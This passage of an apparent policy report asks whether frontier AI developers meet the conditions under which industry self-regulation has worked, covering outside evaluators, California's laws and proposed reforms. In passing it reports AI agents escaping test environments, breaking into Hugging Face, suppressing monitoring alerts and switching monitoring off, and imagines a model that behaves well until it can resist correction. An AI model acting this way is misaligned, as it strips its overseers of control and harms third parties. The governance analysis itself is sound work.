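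Embedding the team gives outsiders much better access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because it can't publish everything they need to know. Six METR staff received company hardware and a place to work, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). They may come across problems they would not have known to ask about. They may also grow friendly with the staff they assess, a familiar route to regulatory capture, so it helps that they publish under METR's name and not Anthropic's.

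### Are the redactions justified?

In the November study, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it could not show readers the evidence itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. In a passage that Brinsa quotes, METR said that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

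Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument deserves more weight in AI than in most industries, because if rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But the same information is valuable to Anthropic, and the company decides what to remove, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy protects the public rather than the business.

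Heavy redaction is avoidable. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that agents inside these companies could escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified. But this risk may be a less sensitive subject than the methods a company uses to speed up its research.

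A government could read the evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do with confidential loan records. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and the company's own analysis. Anthropic would then no longer choose who sees the evidence, though independent researchers still could not check the reasoning.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection to relying on private reviews. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety benchmark because it was trained to. Financial auditors can check accounts against established rules, but AI evaluators have none. Cotra wants the evidence made public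 so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. Until they do, two competent evaluators could study the same data and disagree, and a reader who sees only their conclusions would not know why.

METR avoids the worst conflict of interest in commercial auditing. AI companies give it access to their models and free computing credits, but it relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, so it has less reason to please a client than Gujarat's auditors had before the experiment there. It still depends on companies for access. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May, so METR has not yet lost access because of criticism, but no law requires a company to respond that way.

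### California's verifiers and auditors

Two new California laws address who is fit to check AI companies. Senate Bill 813 concerns independent verifiers, which are state-recognised private organisations that assess developers' safety. Assembly Bill 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors.

The original 2025 proposals show the thinking behind the two laws. Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Under Assembly Bill 1405, auditors would have enrolled with a state agency, which would have published information about them and accepted reports of misconduct.

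A legal defence gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as New Zealand's builders could. The state can reduce this danger by withdrawing recognition from careless certifiers, if it has the expertise to identify careless work on a technology with few agreed tests.

Registration would help the public find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about its work. But certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while factories chose and paid them, and a register alone would not change who chooses and pays auditors. For AI, a state agency could at least choose the evaluator from the register and pay it from a fee on all large developers.

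### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can often tell that a developer has broken a promise long before an evaluator can. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

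The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

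Both sides could be partly right. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs rules about who may pass on what, and an employee with good motives can break them. But dismissing people over contact with an evaluator can frighten their colleagues, whatever the company intended. Outsiders can't judge the case from the public statements, which don't disclose what the researchers told METR, what OpenAI had authorised them to share, or how it had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety.

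California's whistleblower protection may not cover such conversations. Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells an evaluator too much could therefore lose their job without the protection that a complaint to the state would bring.

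The gap matters because outside reviewers rely on what employees tell them. For its November study, METR interviewed Anthropic staff, who could explain what the company's internal figures meant. If staff at any developer fear that a candid answer could end their career, an evaluator may receive every document it requests without being told which one is cause for concern. Legislators could protect good-faith disclosures to recognised evaluators while requiring the evaluators to keep genuine trade secrets confidential.

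## Do AI developers meet the conditions under which self-regulation has worked?

No frontier AI developer fully meets any of the eight conditions that made self-regulation work in older industries, though developers and their regulators partly meet most of them. The two largest gaps are that nobody knows how to control the most capable models reliably and that no concrete standard defines when a model is safe enough. Reforms proposed in 2026 could supply most of what is missing, including a standard, but no law can give developers the knowledge to control these models reliably.

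### The eight conditions

1. Harm, or some warning of it, shows up early. Leak reports told British inspectors which North Sea platforms to visit, whereas New Zealand's walls rotted unseen for years.
2. Companies know how to control the hazard. Accidents at power presses fell by two-thirds after the rules of 1965, which dealt with an old machine that injured people in well-known ways.
3. A concrete standard stands behind the goal. New Zealand's councils had nine lines of criteria for keeping rain out of a house, and they approved thousands of walls that leaked.
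4. Someone independent measures the risk. False reports of compliance in Gujarat fell by about 80% when factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors and engineers re-checked the readings.
5. The regulator has skill, staff and access. HSE's questions led to protected escape routes on oil rigs, while New Zealand had two inspectors for about 1,000 mines, tunnels and quarries.
6. Sanctions can escalate to stopping work. Inspections reduce injuries more reliably when they end in penalties, and no North Sea platform could operate without an accepted safety case.
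7. Companies suffer from each other's accidents. American nuclear operators policed one another because another meltdown could have ruined them all.
8. Workers can object safely. This condition has the weakest evidence, but the researchers who overturned the best-known finding on union safety committees still advised against leaving safety to managers alone.

This list of conditions comes from comparing cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The biologists who paused genetic engineering experiments in 1974 met few of the conditions and did well, although the experiments turned out to be mostly harmless. The list is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for predicting disasters.

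### Can companies see the danger and control it?

The first condition is partly met, because there were many warnings in 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. But unlike a gas leak, AI can interfere with its own warning signs. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Some dangers may also give little warning. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the attack could be the first visible sign.

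The second condition is partly met for misuse and not met for loss of control. Developers can block many requests for help with weapons, and Amodei argues that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. But Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and doubted that they would ever solve these problems perfectly. OpenAI research published in November 2026 also found that models became harder to supervise as they became more capable.

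California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion, which he called "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. If Bonta is right, the company could have prevented the intrusion, much as the managers at Pike River could have acted on their gas readings. OpenAI's reply may help its defence, but it is worse for the case for self-regulation, because it implies that the whole industry has yet to learn how to control its agents. Both could be right, because a properly sealed test environment would have contained the agents even if nobody knew how to make them obey.

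### Is there a standard, and who measures?

AI developers do not meet the third condition. Anthropic keeps redefining its thresholds, and evaluators have not agreed on how to test for the most serious dangers. The White House accord does not solve this because, as Wheeler (2026) points out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. The European Union’s Code of Practice comes closest to meeting the condition, but signatories still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

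Ball suggests regulating the company instead of the individual model, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. That would avoid disputes like the one over whether Anthropic had met its research threshold as a company even if no single model had. It would not settle how much risk a company may take.

AI developers partly meet the condition of independent measurement. Anthropic, where METR has an embedded team, meets it most fully. Other developers have given METR access for a shorter pilot study. METR takes no payment for its reviews but depends on the companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

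### Can a regulator find out and act?

Regulators partly meet the fifth condition. Senate Bill 53 requires developers to give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests, so state officials can see some information that the public cannot. But a summary written by the company is a poor substitute for an inspection. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. The European Commission has stronger powers, but it has been able to evaluate models itself only since August, so its skill is largely untested.

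The sixth condition is also partly met. The Commission can take a model off the European market, and the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, though without a published safety standard. California's fines are small, but Bonta is seeking more by arguing that OpenAI is a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from its risky practices.

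That could hurt a company far more than a $1 million penalty, but courts are slow. Bonta filed the suit almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, and in the meantime the company announced its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Stopping dangerous work inside a company is even harder, because most existing powers apply to models that are on sale.

### Do companies and their staff have reason to speak up?

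AI developers are partly in the position nuclear operators were in, because one company's failure can hurt the others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California now proposes rules for every developer. But an AI company may also win business from a rival in trouble, whereas nuclear utilities hardly competed for customers.

Amodei describes another source of pressure, a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone drawn by one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but it rests on his own account. Developers have also adopted similar weak provisions, such as exceptions that apply when a competitor is careless.

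AI developers partly meet the eighth condition. California protects some employees who report serious dangers, but these protections do not yet cover contractors or former employees. Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously, while OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage others from speaking openly. Safe channels are also not enough on their own. Workers at the Pike River mine repeatedly reported dangerous methane, but the mine kept running.

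### The case for relying on frameworks

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the most developed argument for management-based regulation of AI. Coglianese and Crum think AI systems vary too much and change too fast for prescriptive rules. For example, a rule against using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode. They therefore want the law to make each company keep its AI on a "leash" by looking for hazards, writing a plan and watching its systems continuously.

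Their evidence includes Bennear's finding that planning laws reduced toxic pollution, and research linking food-safety plans to less foodborne illness. But factories pollute every day and food poisoning is common, so companies and regulators can see whether those plans are working. They can't get that feedback on plans to prevent a rare catastrophe.

Coglianese and Crum warn that without oversight a company may just "go through the motions", and they call for audits of some kind. For riskier systems, they suggest that a regulator might have to approve the company's plan. One of their examples is the self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona road in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her as a person. They think an outside reviewer might have told the company to do more testing at night. By this standard, California's present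 law is lax, because it requires neither an audit nor approval.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends Senate Bill 53 as a way to learn. Governments face a version of Collingridge's dilemma over AI. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. This is a good argument for a first law. But the report says that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. The law's approach needs more independent measurement and regulatory capacity than California has yet.

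The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that share a basic design, centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The shared design makes it easier for a company to comply in all three states, but any weakness in it would also be present in all three.

Some commentators would rely on companies even more. Howell (2026) argues in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* that AI leaders should look for solutions within their own companies instead of passing the problem to politicians. Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but notes that it leaves questions open. Voluntary schemes can start quickly and change easily,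 but the chemical industry's record under Responsible Care gives little reason to expect them to reduce harms that fall mainly on other people.

### California's plan

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would move California away from relying on company frameworks. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to show that they could shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

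The experts who advised on the plan also recommended several less dramatic changes, which Lost Coast Outpost lists:

- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- Officials would consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer hired their own.
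- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

Judging by Gujarat, assigning auditors may be the most valuable idea on the list, but the plan only asks the state to consider it.

Writing the standards will be harder than recommending them. If researchers cannot yet agree on how to test whether a model might escape human control, California could adopt a precise test that measures the wrong thing, as Class 0 did at Grenfell. The state could reduce this danger by revising its standards often and starting with things people can already test, such as whether a test environment is isolated.

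The shutdown power also depends on the state finding out in time, and even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work at Hugging Face. A shutdown order would not undo damage already done, and it might not stop copies that someone had already stolen.

None of this is law yet. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill containing a similar shutdown power (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

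### An industry body modelled on finance

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms must join FINRA to do business, and more than 3,000 belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects members and can fine or ban them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

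For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and make every large developer join an industry body. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum, an association that included all the major developers except xAI in April 2026. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them afterwards. Major changes would need the agency's approval within months.

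If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological knowledge, the developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model without them, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body did nothing, the agency might be able to sue.

This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the industry writes the rules together. It would help attract experts, because member fees could pay salaries that a government agency cannot match. It would also end the advantage of skipping safety work, since every competitor would face the same rules.

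The main risk is that members of an industry body agree on weak rules, as happened with the American Petroleum Institute's safety standards. An AI body might have only about a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power, but argues that an agency can watch a dozen companies more closely than it can watch thousands. That is true if the agency has its own experts, but an agency that relies on the industry body for expertise will struggle to tell when a rule is too weak.

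### The antitrust obstacle

A company can delay its own model whenever it likes, but competitors that agree to delay theirs risk breaking antitrust law. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

Even sharing safety information can be risky, and Ball suggests that companies do it through a government agency or another authorised body. Joint restraint is harder to arrange. Most frameworks let a developer relax its precautions if a competitor is careless. Developers would therefore benefit from binding one another to take precautions, but the law discourages private agreements to do so.

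Legislation can remove the obstacle in two ways. It can require every company to take the same precaution, so that they need no agreement, or it can authorise a supervised body to coordinate them, as it does in finance. The second way needs careful limits, because AI companies with permission to discuss safety delays could drift into discussing prices or how to keep out newcomers. An industry body supervised the Nasdaq stock market, yet in 1994 researchers found that dealers there were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept trading costs high for investors.

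### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the legislation he proposes:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
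2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, internal use or training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period limits how soon a much more capable model can help to improve later ones.
5. Legislation moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use would go further than the existing laws and fill the largest gap under the sixth condition. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. That safeguard was missing when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's withdrawal in June.

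Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. That wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for everyone. The difference is consistent with his argument that a company can be more cautious when its competitors must take the same care, and it shows that a company acting alone may do little.

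*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised legislation, but one policy scholar told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

### What each reform would add

| Condition | Now | California's plan | Industry body | Amodei's proposals |
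|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Partly met | Faster and wider incident reports | Only if its rules require reports | Compulsory incident reports |
| Knowledge of how to control the hazard | Partly met for misuse, unmet for loss of control | Possible cap on self-improvement buys time | Members could pool research | Slower progress buys time |
| Concrete standard | Unmet | The state writes it | The industry writes it and an agency approves it | Compulsory tests would need a pass mark |
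| Independent measurement | Partly met | Strong if the state assigns auditors | Depends on who does the audits | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| Capable regulator | Partly met | Better information | Fees pay for experts | Much better access |
| Power to stop work | Partly met | Emergency shutdown | Suspensions and bans | Power to block release, internal use and training |
| Shared consequences | Partly met | Same baseline for all in California | Same rules for all members | Same rules for all American developers |
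| Safe objection | Partly met | Covers contractors and former staff | Thomas recommends strong protection | Not one of the five principles |

The reforms could be combined. An industry body could draft technical tests quickly, a public agency could reject weak ones, and state-assigned auditors could apply the rest. Amodei's waiting period would give the auditors time to finish. But none of the reforms in the table is a method for making a highly capable model reliably obey. A government can only slow development until someone finds such a method, or require evidence before development continues.

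### What if there is no second chance?

Nearly every regime in the older industries improved after people died. Britain required safety cases after Piper Alpha, and New Zealand created a new safety regulator after Pike River. A large enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the rules.

Thomas argues that lawsuits cannot solve this problem. A company that caused a catastrophe could never pay for all the damage, so it has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond what it could pay for. Private insurance has similar limits. American nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, and the government provides cover above that.

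Defenders of flexible regulation can answer that companies can learn without a catastrophe. Norway tracks near misses offshore, and developers learned about weak test environments from the Hugging Face intrusion, which did far less harm than an attack on a power grid would. This answer is strong for dangers that usually appear first in a mild form, but much weaker for an engineered pandemic or a model that behaves well until it has the means to resist correction. The enforcement pyramid offers little protection against those dangers. Someone outside the company would have to judge the precautions before the work began, as Britain's offshore inspectors did, but with much less experience to draw on.
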